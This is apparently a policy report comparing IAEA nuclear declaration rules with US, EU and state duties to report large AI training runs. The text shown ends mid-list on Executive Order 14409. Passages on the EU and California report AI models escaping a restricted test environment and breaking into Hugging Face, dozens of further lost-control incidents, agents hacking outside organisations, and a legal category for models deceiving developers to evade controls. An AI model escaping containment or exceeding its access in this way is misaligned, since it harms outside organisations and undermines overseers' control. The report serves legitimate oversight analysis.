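Stronger evidence emerged only after the fall of Bashar al-Assad's government. In August 2026 inspectors visited Dair Alzour and a second site that the new authorities had identified. They found about 73 tons of natural uranium metal, including 55 tons of fuel rods, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN report says Syria was building nuclear reactor*. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said the reactor had been almost complete when Israel destroyed it, and The Brussels Times' *Nuclear reactor found in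 Syria was likely used to produce weapons* (2026) reported that only the fuel was missing.

Syria's reactor was so close to completion that Syria may have been near the deadline even under the original rule. It could still have claimed that it planned to load the fuel later, so its notice was not yet due. The modified rule removed that excuse, since Syria must have decided to build the reactor years before. The rule gave the Board a clear legal basis for its finding, but the IAEA got no warning because Syria ignored the duty to notify it. Foreign governments found the facilities at both Dair Alzour and Fordow without relying on a declaration.

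### How far a training run resembles a nuclear plant

The data centre is the part of AI development that most resembles a nuclear plant. It is large and expensive, stays in one place and uses a great deal of electricity. Belfield estimates that the largest training run possible by 2030 would need a data centre drawing 5 gigawatts, as much as the largest nuclear power stations produce. An operator could report such a site when it decides to build, much as states do under modified Code 3.1. Outsiders could also see the construction.

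The design of a data centre shows much less about how its owner will use it than the design of a nuclear facility does. A centrifuge plant enriches uranium, and inspectors can work out roughly how much, whereas a data centre can be used to train a new model one month and to answer customers' questions the next. A regulator can count the chips to work out the largest training run the owner could carry out, but can't learn from the count what the owner plans to train.

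A training run is more like operating a plant than building one, and safeguards agreements treat operation and construction separately. Operators keep accounts of nuclear material, and the state reports changes within 30 days of the end of the month in which they happen. The reports include notes on the expected operating programme. This routine reporting has attracted far less attention than Code 3.1, but it is probably the better model for declaring training runs.

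Training runs also happen much faster than nuclear construction. A 180-day lead time is short for a plant that takes seven years to build, but it is longer than the roughly 145 days that 20,000 recent chips would need for a run of 10^26 FLOP. A developer also has far more freedom to change plans than the owner of a half-built enrichment plant, and can change the model's size, the training data or the data centre within days. If governments demanded full details of a run as soon as a developer decided on it, much of the information would be out of date before training started. The staged approach of 1992 could help, with the developer sending a short notice first and adding details later. But Fordow shows the risk of using the decision itself as the trigger, because a company could easily claim that it had only been considering a run.

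IAEA inspectors can count uranium, and they can wipe surfaces in a plant to find particles that show what it has processed. In Syria, they could still examine tons of uranium almost 19 years after the bombing. A training run has no equivalent material. It produces files that the developer can copy, move or delete, and the chips look the same afterwards. Chips are easier to control before they reach the data centre, because so few companies can make them. Belfield counts one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each item on the main international list of dual-use nuclear goods. An agency might therefore find AI chips easier to track than nuclear equipment, but have more difficulty establishing what anyone has used them for.

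The greatest difference between nuclear reporting and the reporting of training runs is legal. Code 3.1 is backed by a treaty, a right to send inspectors, and a Board that can report a state to the Security Council. This system has produced early notices from cooperative states and clearer grounds for accusing the others, though it did not stop Syria or give inspectors access to Isfahan. No such international system exists for training runs, although several proposals would create a body like the IAEA for AI.

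Such a body would also have to cover states that the NPT treats as exceptions. The treaty does not require the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, which include the United States and China, to accept IAEA safeguards, and their voluntary agreements cover much less. Other states complained about this unequal treatment throughout the negotiations of the 1990s. The United States and China are also home to the leading AI developers, so an international duty to declare training runs would do little unless it bound those two countries first.

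## From a proposed national registry to United States reporting rules, 2023 to January 2025

When ChatGPT became popular in early 2023, governments had no AI equivalent of the IAEA's design questionnaires. In July 2023, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023), which proposed that each country keep a registry of its most powerful models and require developers to register them. Gillian Hadfield held a chair at the University of Toronto and had advised OpenAI on policy since 2018, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was Carnegie's president, and Tim O'Reilly ran a technology publishing company.

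### The Carnegie proposal

The register would cover models slightly above the level of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Governments would define that level by size, such as parameters or training compute, and by capabilities. Developers would describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to a secure government office, but would not hand over the model or the data. Hadfield and colleagues suggested that the United States initially house the register in the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security, and thought existing laws might be enough to start it.

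The proposal would also make it illegal to use an unregistered model. Customers would then have a reason to ask developers for proof of registration, so the government would not have to find every unregistered model itself.

Hadfield and colleagues expected most developers to comply, so the few who avoided registering would stand out and draw law enforcement's attention. The register would also help officials enforce export controls and restrictions on biological weapons, and give the government some expertise of its own. The American register would be confidential, whereas the EU's draft AI Act at the time would have put details of models in a public database. It would impose no other duties at first, though governments could later add licences for particular uses, such as managing a power grid.

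The proposal was closer to a licence than it first appears, because the government could remove a model from the register for deceptive disclosure, and nobody could then legally use it. It was weaker as a source of early warning, because it set no deadline before training, its ban applied only to use, and a developer cannot describe a model's known capabilities until it has trained at least part of the model. *AI Model Registries* (2024), written with Cuéllar and O'Reilly, developed the idea more fully. By then the US government had chosen an approach with no register and more emphasis on plans.

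### Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI, which Pistillo and colleagues call the "first living example" of a compute threshold. Section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring information from companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" dual-use foundation models. The order used this term for general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that are good at, or could easily be modified to be good at, seriously dangerous tasks, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons.

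The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War that gives the president broad powers over private industry for national defence. Companies had to report, "on an ongoing basis", on:

- any training under way or planned, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights (its parameters), and how they kept them secure
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous or unwanted behaviour, and what the company had done in response.

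The order did not specifically require companies to report the model's size or training data, which Hadfield and colleagues had wanted. Its requirements focused more on theft and test results. Until official guidance on testing was ready, companies had to report any tests of whether a model could help people acquire biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, influence events, or copy itself.

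The general threshold was 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, so developers could not avoid it by changing the number format. A congressional report put this threshold slightly above the compute used for GPT-4, according to Wired's *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government* (2024). The reporting duty therefore applied mainly to models that did not yet exist.

The lower threshold of 10^23 operations applied only to models trained using "primarily biological sequence data", such as DNA or protein sequences. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* identified a gap in this rule. A model trained with 10^25 operations on data that was 40% protein sequences and 60% ordinary text would use 100 times the threshold amount, but its developer would not have to report it because most of the data was not biological.

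The order also required owners of large computing clusters to report each cluster's location and total computing power. The threshold was a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100-class chips. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size would reach 10^26 operations in 29 days. A cluster of 20,000 such chips could also complete a run of 10^26 operations but would fall below the cluster threshold, so the government would depend on the developer to report the run.

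The order also told Commerce to propose rules, under a separate law on economic emergencies, requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer training a large model on their machines. Commerce proposed such a rule in January 2024. All these thresholds were provisional, and Commerce could replace them.

### The survey of January 2024

Commerce met its deadline by sending a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models, according to its later account in the Federal Register (2024). That day Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, told an audience at Stanford that companies would have to inform the government "every time they train a new large language model" and share their safety data. Her description was broader than the order, which applied only above the thresholds. She did not say what the government might do with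 the information.

Little else about the survey is public. Three days after Raimondo's speech, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) confirmed that companies now had to report information, "especially AI safety test results". The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal analysis from July 2024, found that the government had released no further details of the requirements. In September, Commerce disclosed the survey's date and confirmed that it covered the subjects in section 4.2, but did not give the number of companies or models.

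In the same notice, Commerce estimated that "between zero and 15" companies exceeded the thresholds for models or clusters. The notice came more than seven months after the survey, so Commerce probably knew the number more precisely and did not want to reveal it. Under the Defense Production Act, the department could not publish companies' answers unless the president found that keeping them secret would harm national defence.

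In October 2024 the administration announced that agencies had completed all the order's first-year tasks on schedule (White House, *Key AI Accomplishments*, 2024). The announcement showed outsiders that Commerce had required the reports, but not whether they were accurate or had changed any decision.

### The proposed rule of September 2024

A single survey goes out of date once companies plan new runs. On 9 September 2024, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also administers export controls, proposed a rule that would make the reporting permanent. Its announcement, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), presented the rule as a way to assess AI capabilities relevant to defence.

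The procedure had five steps, set out in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024):

1. On 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, a company emails BIS if it is conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or plans one within six months. Acquiring a large cluster also counts.
2. BIS sends questions, and the company has 30 days to answer. The questions must cover the subjects in section 4.2, but BIS can add others.
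3. If a notice or an answer is incomplete, BIS says so and the company has 14 days to correct it. BIS can repeat this step until it is satisfied.
4. If BIS wants an answer clarified, the company has seven days to reply and can ask for more time.
5. When the company has nothing left to report, it confirms this every quarter for seven quarters. After that it can stop writing until it has a new run or cluster to declare.

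The duty applied to American companies, including their foreign branches, and to citizens, permanent residents and anyone in the United States. BIS raised the network speed threshold for reporting clusters from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that all the machines be in one data centre. It left biological models to a separate survey.

Under the proposal, companies could train a model without waiting for BIS to approve the run, and BIS could keep asking questions during training.

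### A run planned for the spring

Suppose the rule had been in force in 2025. In December 2024 a company decides to start a run of just over 10^26 operations on 1 May 2025. With 20,000 recent chips, it expects the run to take about 145 days.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 15 January 2025 | The company declares the run, which falls within the six months to 15 July |
| 22 January | BIS sends its questions |
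| 21 February | Answers due |
| 28 February | BIS tells the company that an answer is incomplete |
| 14 March | Corrected answer due |
| 15 April | Second quarterly notice, again listing the run |
| 1 May | Training starts |
| 15 July | Third notice, with the run still going |
| 23 September | Training ends |
| 15 October | Fourth notice, covering the quarter in which the run ended |
| 15 January 2026 to 15 July 2027 | Seven confirmations, if the company has nothing new to report |

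BIS learns of the run 106 days before it starts and has the company's corrected answers 48 days before. Even if the company had made its plans by 15 October 2024, it would not have had to declare them then, because the six months from that date ended on 15 April. A company that plans far enough ahead would generally give between three and six months' notice.

A company that decided late to train a model would give less notice, or none. If it decided on 20 January to start training on 1 March, its next notice would be due on 15 April, 45 days into the run. With a cluster of 100,000 chips, it could start on 1 February, finish on 2 March and tell BIS six weeks later. Late decisions about runs this large are probably uncommon, since companies reserve chips months ahead, but a company that already owns the chips can change its plans quickly. The proposal also did not define when an idea becomes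 a plan, which left it open to the same disputes over dates as modified Code 3.1.

Also requiring companies to notify BIS before training starts would have closed most of this gap. Quarterly dates are easier for companies to follow, which BIS gave as a reason for choosing them, but they suit a survey of the industry better than an early warning system.

### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

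Opponents of the order mostly attacked its legal basis. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, told reporters that there was "not a national emergency" on AI (Politico's *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024)). At a U.S. House hearing that March, the chair, Nancy Mace, asked what AI notices had to do with defence production.

Rounds's objection is weak because the Defense Production Act is also meant to secure defence supplies in peacetime, and the order used section 705 of the Act rather than its powers to commandeer goods. Section 705 lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to administer the Act, including for studies of whether American industry can support national defence. BIS regularly uses this power to survey industries, and surveyed the AI sector in 1994. The Institute for Law & AI considered both the emergency argument and the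 production argument "legally dubious".

Commerce answered Mace's question in the proposed rule. It said manufacturers were already putting AI into military vehicles, signals intelligence equipment and cybersecurity software. The government therefore needed to know, it argued, which companies were building the most capable models, whether those models were reliable and safe from theft, and whether adversaries might use similar ones to make weapons.

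Mehra's *Executive Orders on AI* (2025) makes a more careful case against the order. Mehra concedes that section 705 is broad and that Biden could plausibly rely on it. But the section covers only information needed to administer the Act, and Mehra reads the Act as being about supplying tangible goods in actual or foreseeable emergencies. The order's stated concerns also included discrimination, fraud and lost jobs. Courts might therefore conclude that the president was using a defence law to prepare general regulation of AI. Under the major questions doctrine, judges hesitate to find powers of great economic or political significance in a law unless Congress clearly granted them.

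That argument is weaker against the reporting duty than against the order as a whole. Section 4.2 refers to national defence and critical infrastructure, which fall within the Act's defined purpose, and does not mention discrimination or jobs. Mehra also thinks courts would probably let a president require AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. Courts could have upheld much of section 4.2 on those grounds, though requiring safety test results with no clear link to defence would have been harder to justify.

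The better objection was Mace's complaint that the new powers had "no logical sunset" (The Washington Times, 2024). Earlier surveys had described an industry at one moment, whereas section 4.2 had no end date. Even the Institute for Law & AI, which rejected the other objections, found this unusual and saw a risk of executive overreach. It noted that President George H. W. Bush, when he renewed the Act in 1992, had criticised even ordinary peacetime surveys under section 705 as intrusive. Congress must renew the Act every few years, but it could easily do so without debating AI reports. A law written for the purpose would have been a sounder basis for a permanent duty to report.

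### Cost and coverage

Commerce estimated that the new respondents would together spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. For 15 companies, that is an average of 333 hours each, or about eight weeks of one person's work. Mehra expected significant costs, including specialist staff and delayed products, but gave no figures. Commerce had an interest in a low estimate, but even several times as much work would cost little compared with the roughly $70 million in chip time that Heim and Koessler estimated for a run of 10^26 FLOP. Reporting also seems unlikely to have delayed products much, since companies did not have to wait for an answer. Confidentiality was a more serious worry, because hackers had broken into Commerce officials' email in 2023.

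Others thought the duty was reasonable or wanted it to go further. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, called it proportionate when companies were spending billions and their chief executives were warning of superintelligence. In a comment by Chaudhry (2024), the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, asked BIS for broader quarterly reports, a confidential channel for employees of AI companies, and a registry of chips. The proposed rule gave BIS few ways to check what companies told it, and the channel and registry would have added some. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, raised the familiar objection that a dangerous model may fall below the threshold.

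### Revocation in January 2025

Public comments closed on 11 October 2024. President Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025, before Commerce had issued a final rule, and revoked Executive Order 14110 that day through Executive Order 14148. The proposed rule never took effect, so no company had to send a quarterly notice under it. The mandatory survey is the only part of the reporting scheme for developers that Commerce is publicly known to have carried out.

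The public does not know what happened to the survey answers. After the order was revoked, the Defense Production Act still protected information that companies had already supplied, so the answers did not become available to researchers or other governments. Outsiders therefore cannot use the survey to judge whether companies declare their plans honestly or whether advance notice helps an agency prepare.

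Trump's revocation removed the instruction to collect reports but left the Defense Production Act, the law behind it, in place. Besides the revoked order, the proposed rule cited the Act and a 2012 order under which Commerce runs its industry surveys. As long as Congress keeps the Act in force, a later president could probably order a similar survey without new legislation.

Biden's use of the Act also set a precedent for stronger demands. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act's compulsory powers against Anthropic, an AI developer that refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, argued that the reporting duty had made it harder for a company to claim that the Act does not cover AI at all. Rozenshtein also found it ironic that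 Republicans had called Biden's far milder use of the Act overreach.

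## The European Union's notification duty, 2024 to 2026

The European Union had already passed its own notification duty when Trump revoked the American reporting scheme in January 2025. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. Because the Act regulates products on the European market, it gives the Commission a strong sanction against companies that want European customers, but it is much less clear on models that a company never sells.

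### Who has to notify, and when

Article 51 creates a class of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" for models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can change that threshold through secondary legislation. It can also designate a model below it, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that American state bills often set higher thresholds.

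Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the condition, or after "it becomes known that it will be met". The second trigger makes the duty a form of advance notification. Recital 112, in the Act's preamble, gives the reason: training "takes considerable planning which includes the upfront allocation of compute resources", so a provider can know before training is complete that a model will cross the threshold.

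The European Commission goes further in its guidelines of July 2025, which say it expects developers to estimate the total before the large pre-training run starts, not just before it ends. They do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

It is less clear how certain a developer has to be. Erben and colleagues proposed that the duty arise when a developer commits resources to pre-training, and thought the Commission should clarify what counts as reasonable certainty. Under the guidelines, a notice may be due once the developer "can reasonably foresee" that crossing the threshold is "reasonably likely". A developer whose estimate is just under 10^25 therefore has some discretion, but it must still notify the Commission if later training, even after release, will take the model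 over the threshold.

The duty can also fall on a company that modifies someone else's model. If the original carries systemic risk and the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute, the Commission treats the modifier as the provider of a new model, and the modifier must notify the Commission of it. For an original trained with 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, the modification would have to use more than 8 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications passed the one-third threshold.

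### One model from estimate to release

The company from the first section plans a run of 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP on 20,000 recent chips at 40% utilisation. Suppose it completes its estimate on 1 March 2027 and starts training a week later.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | The company estimates that it will exceed 10^25 FLOP |
| 8 March | Pre-training starts |
| 15 March | Last day for the notice |
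| 22 March | The run passes 10^25 FLOP |
| 12 April | Pre-training ends |

The company sends its notice to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The office provides a dedicated email address and practical guidance on what to send, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The notice can be very short and can arrive a week after training has started, which raises the question of whether the two-week deadline is early enough.

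The classification takes effect without a Commission decision. According to the guidelines, the company takes on the duties for systemic-risk models as soon as its model meets the condition, which here happens on 22 March. It must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. The Commission considers a model's life to begin with the large pre-training run and to include everything the company later does to the model. One notice could therefore cover years of updates if the company builds them all on the same pre-trained model.

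Next, the model should appear on the Commission's public list of systemic-risk models. Article 52 sets no deadline for adding a model and does not specify whether the list should include models still in training. The Commission does not appear to have published the list as of early December 2026.

Companies provide the detailed information in two further documents under the 2025 Code of Practice. The Code is voluntary, but following it is the most straightforward way for a company to show that it complies with the Act. A company that signs the Code's safety chapter writes a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it manages risk across its models, and a report on each model. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the framework must identify who is responsible for overseeing risks, owning them, monitoring them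 and checking that the controls work. The July 2025 guidelines set no dates for either document. A company that does not sign must explain its own measures to the AI Office and may receive more requests for information and for access to its models.

### Arguing for an exemption

A provider can argue in its notice that its model is an exception and carries no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof and should submit benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model does not exist yet. The Commission also strongly advises it to describe the model's architecture, number of parameters, training data and methods, and expected use of tools. A provider that accepts the systemic-risk classification does not have to disclose any of this in its notice. The AI Office may therefore receive more information at this early stage about models that their developers consider less dangerous.

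The provider's best argument is that its model will not be among the most advanced. The Commission treats that standard as changing over time, so a model trained with 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP might match the leading models one year and fall far behind them a few years later. If the Commission keeps the threshold at 10^25 FLOP while the leading models grow, more providers will be able to make this argument, and the AI Office will have to judge more forecasts.

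A provider cannot get an exemption by promising safeguards. In the Commission's view, a dangerous model with good safeguards is still a systemic-risk model, and the safeguards count towards the provider's duty to reduce the risk. This makes sense, because an exempt provider would no longer have that duty and could drop the safeguards.

Article 52 gives the Commission no deadline for its decision. If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it must first send the provider a draft and hear its response. The provider must comply with all its duties in the meantime, so submitting a weak case does not delay them. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider, but the provider must notify it again if the facts change substantially. The Commission can also designate the model later on other grounds. The provider can ask it to reconsider such a designation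 after six months, but must give new reasons.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine providers for ignoring it until 2 August 2026. In the meantime, it could still designate a model as posing systemic risk if the provider failed to notify it. Developers who were already training or planning a systemic-risk model for the European market when the duty took effect had until 16 August 2025 to notify the Commission. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

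A provider that fails to notify now risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover if that turnover is above €500 million, or up to €15 million if it is smaller. The Commission can also fine providers for giving false, incomplete or misleading answers to its requests, or for refusing it access to a model, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). It can order a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model, but will usually hold talks first. During these talks, the provider can offer commitments, which the Commission then makes binding.

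The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties, so the office must have some idea which companies these are, from notices or its own research. More than 30 companies received requests, most of them not yet in informal contact with the office. 虎嗅网's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal analysis, names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the recipients, but Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not said whether OpenAI or Anthropic received one.

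The Commission does not appear to have disclosed how many notices it has received under Article 52, or whether any provider has won an exemption. Its public enforcement has concerned information requests and incidents rather than missing notices. In September it confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report about AI agents that used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. A spokesman would not say when the report arrived, although the Act requires providers to report serious incidents without undue delay.

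The office is also small for the job. Just over 40 of its more than 140 staff work in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has said that enforcement is "not on the level" he would like (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

The "digital omnibus", a package of amendments adopted in 2026, did not change the notification duty. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those built into regulated products, to December 2027 and August 2028. The official text of Article 52, which includes the amendments, still has the two-week deadline, the right to contest a classification and the duty to publish a list.

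### Models that stay inside the company

The duty falls on "providers", which the Act defines as those who place a model on the EU market. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". 虎嗅网 concludes from these two definitions that the duties apply only once a company has placed a model on the market. On that reading, Article 52 could hardly work as advance notification, because no company would be a provider while training its first large model.

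The guidelines avoid this result because developers are expected to give notice before training, and the model's life is counted from pre-training. This fits the second trigger in Article 52 better, since a company can know that a model "will" meet the condition only before the model meets it. But the guidelines' instructions for August 2025 covered developers who were training a model "with a view to" placing it on the market. A company's intentions therefore seem to matter, and outsiders cannot easily check them. The IAEA had much the same problem checking Iran's account of when it decided to build at Fordow.

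The guidelines partly close the gap for models that a company uses but never releases. They treat a model as on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A bank that trained its own model to decide on European customers' loans would probably be covered. An AI developer that used a model only to design its next model would have a much stronger argument that the Act does not apply, though the Commission might reply that this research is essential to the products it sells. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that keeping a model in-house puts it outside the Act.

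This became a practical question in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from a restricted test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the incident from a company blog post. Google and Anthropic later disclosed similar incidents during tests. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that legal experts questioned how far the Commission's powers extend in such cases.

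Accounts of the law differ. Stan wrote that the Commission can evaluate models before release, while the New York Times, in Uuk's summary, reported that the Act generally exempts testing before release. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that companies may not have to report future ones. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that by mid-October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. The investigation may clarify which duties apply during testing, but only the Court of Justice could give a binding answer.

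The duty has a similar gap for foreign developers. A foreign developer must notify the Commission if it places a model on the EU market, wherever it trained the model, but not if it clearly excludes the EU. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU, the Commission would treat that company as the provider. The company would have to notify the Commission about a training run that it did not plan and may know little about.

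The same thing can happen within one company. Suppose a developer trains a model above the threshold purely for research, then decides a year later to sell it in Europe. If the research exemption covered the original run, the company would not have to notify the AI Office until it made that decision. The office would still learn of the model before European customers could use it, but a year after the run had ended.

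## American and Chinese rules, 2025 to 2026

After President Trump revoked the federal reporting scheme, American states wrote their own laws for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. California passed its law in September 2025, New York finalized its own in March 2026, and Illinois followed in July. These laws mostly require companies to report when they release a model or when something goes wrong. China also checks AI services at release. Two Californian bills proposed in December 2026 would extend oversight to training itself.

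### SB 53 covers a run at the start but hears of it at release

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text, which defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who "has trained, or initiated the training of" such a model and has used, or intends to use, that much computing power. A company therefore becomes a frontier developer on the day it starts a large enough run, but it does not have to tell the state that it has started.

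The main disclosure is a transparency report, which the developer publishes on its website by the time it deploys the model. The report lists the model's release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions on use, along with a way to contact the company. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. No developer has to disclose the amount of compute, the size of the model or the dates of training, so officials can learn from the report only that the training run exceeded 10^26 operations.

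Suppose a company with $1 billion in revenue starts a run of just over 10^26 FLOP on 1 March 2027, finishes on 24 July and releases the model on 1 October. If it plans to sell the model in Europe, it has to notify the EU's AI Office by mid-March. Its California report is due on 1 October, 214 days after training began.

California might learn something earlier. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models. They send these summaries every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. If the company used its new model for its own research in August, a summary might reach the office before the release. The state keeps the summaries confidential. They also cover models that a company never sells, which the EU's duty may not cover.

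A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days. If the incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The law defines these incidents narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, also counts. The only other incident that counts is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

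OpenAI's models apparently injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so the incident would probably fit only the category for deception, if any. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the company had failed to secure and monitor its tests. OpenAI later acknowledged 79 other incidents in which it lost control of models or models gained access to outside networks, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

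SB 53 also leaves unclear whether a company must report an incident that occurs partway through a training run. The law defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. Halfway through a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations, the company is already a frontier developer but, under a literal reading, does not yet have a frontier model.

The state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to these definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, which gives the state a regular opportunity to fix such problems. The department must consider two things that a duty of advance notification would depend on: whether companies can tell before training that the law covers them, and whether outsiders can check this.

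*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends the general approach, describing SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy by letting companies design their own safety practices while government bodies check their claims. On that view, reports at release are useful even though they come too late for early warning. But these reports leave out any model that a company trains and then abandons before release.

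### New York's statement and Illinois's audits

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) comes closer to advance notification. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the state's Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, according to the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. The statement gives the company's identity and contact details, as well as information about its owners if it is privately or closely held. Large developers also pay a share of the department's costs.

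From the statement, officials learn which companies might train a frontier model in New York, but not when a run will start or how large it will be. They still have a list of companies to question, which the federal government had to compile itself before its January 2024 survey.

The RAISE Act applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, according to IRMI, an insurance training publisher. A company that did all its development in Texas might not have to file until it offered the model to New Yorkers.

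New York's original RAISE Act had two thresholds, 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Legislators then replaced much of its text with language from California's SB 53, including the definition of which models the law covers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as SB 53, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Companies must report incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's. A company active in both states will probably have to meet New York's deadline.

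Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, became law on 6 July 2026. Like the other two laws, it requires companies to disclose their safety practices and report serious incidents. Its main addition, highlighted in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), is an annual audit by an independent third party. The auditor assesses the company's internal controls and whether it has substantially complied with the act. The company publishes a summary and a redacted report, and sends them to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, according to Greenberg Traurig, a law firm.

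According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law's whistleblower protections and a requirement to disclose information to the state apply from 1 January 2027. Large developers' duties on frameworks and audits begin on 1 January 2028. An auditor might find a large training run that the company had wrongly treated as exempt, but perhaps not until a year after the run ended.

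The table lists the reports under the three laws that bear most on training.

| State | What a large developer reports | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Intended uses, release date, summaries of risk assessments | The public | At or before release |
| California | Summaries of risks from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on the company's own schedule |
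| California | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days |
| New York | The company's identity and ownership | Department of Financial Services | Before developing, deploying or operating a model in the state |
| New York | Critical safety incidents | Department of Financial Services | Within 72 hours |
| Illinois | Results of an independent audit | The public, the emergency agency and the attorney general | Every year from 2028 |

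Lawyers disagree about how consistent these laws are. Davis Wright Tremaine considers them similar enough to form a national standard in practice, whereas Levi and colleagues call them part of a growing patchwork. The differences matter less for early warning than for a company's lawyers, because none of the three laws appears to require a notice for each new training run.

### Executive Order 14409

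Trump signed an AI order of his own on 2 June 2026. Executive Order 14409 addresses the cybersecurity risks of frontier models, and Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes it as a marked change from his largely hands-off approach. It told officials to design a voluntary scheme within 60 days. Wilson Sonsini (2026), another law firm, sets out three steps that a developer may take:

1. It asks the government whether a model in development would count as a "covered frontier model".
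2. It gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
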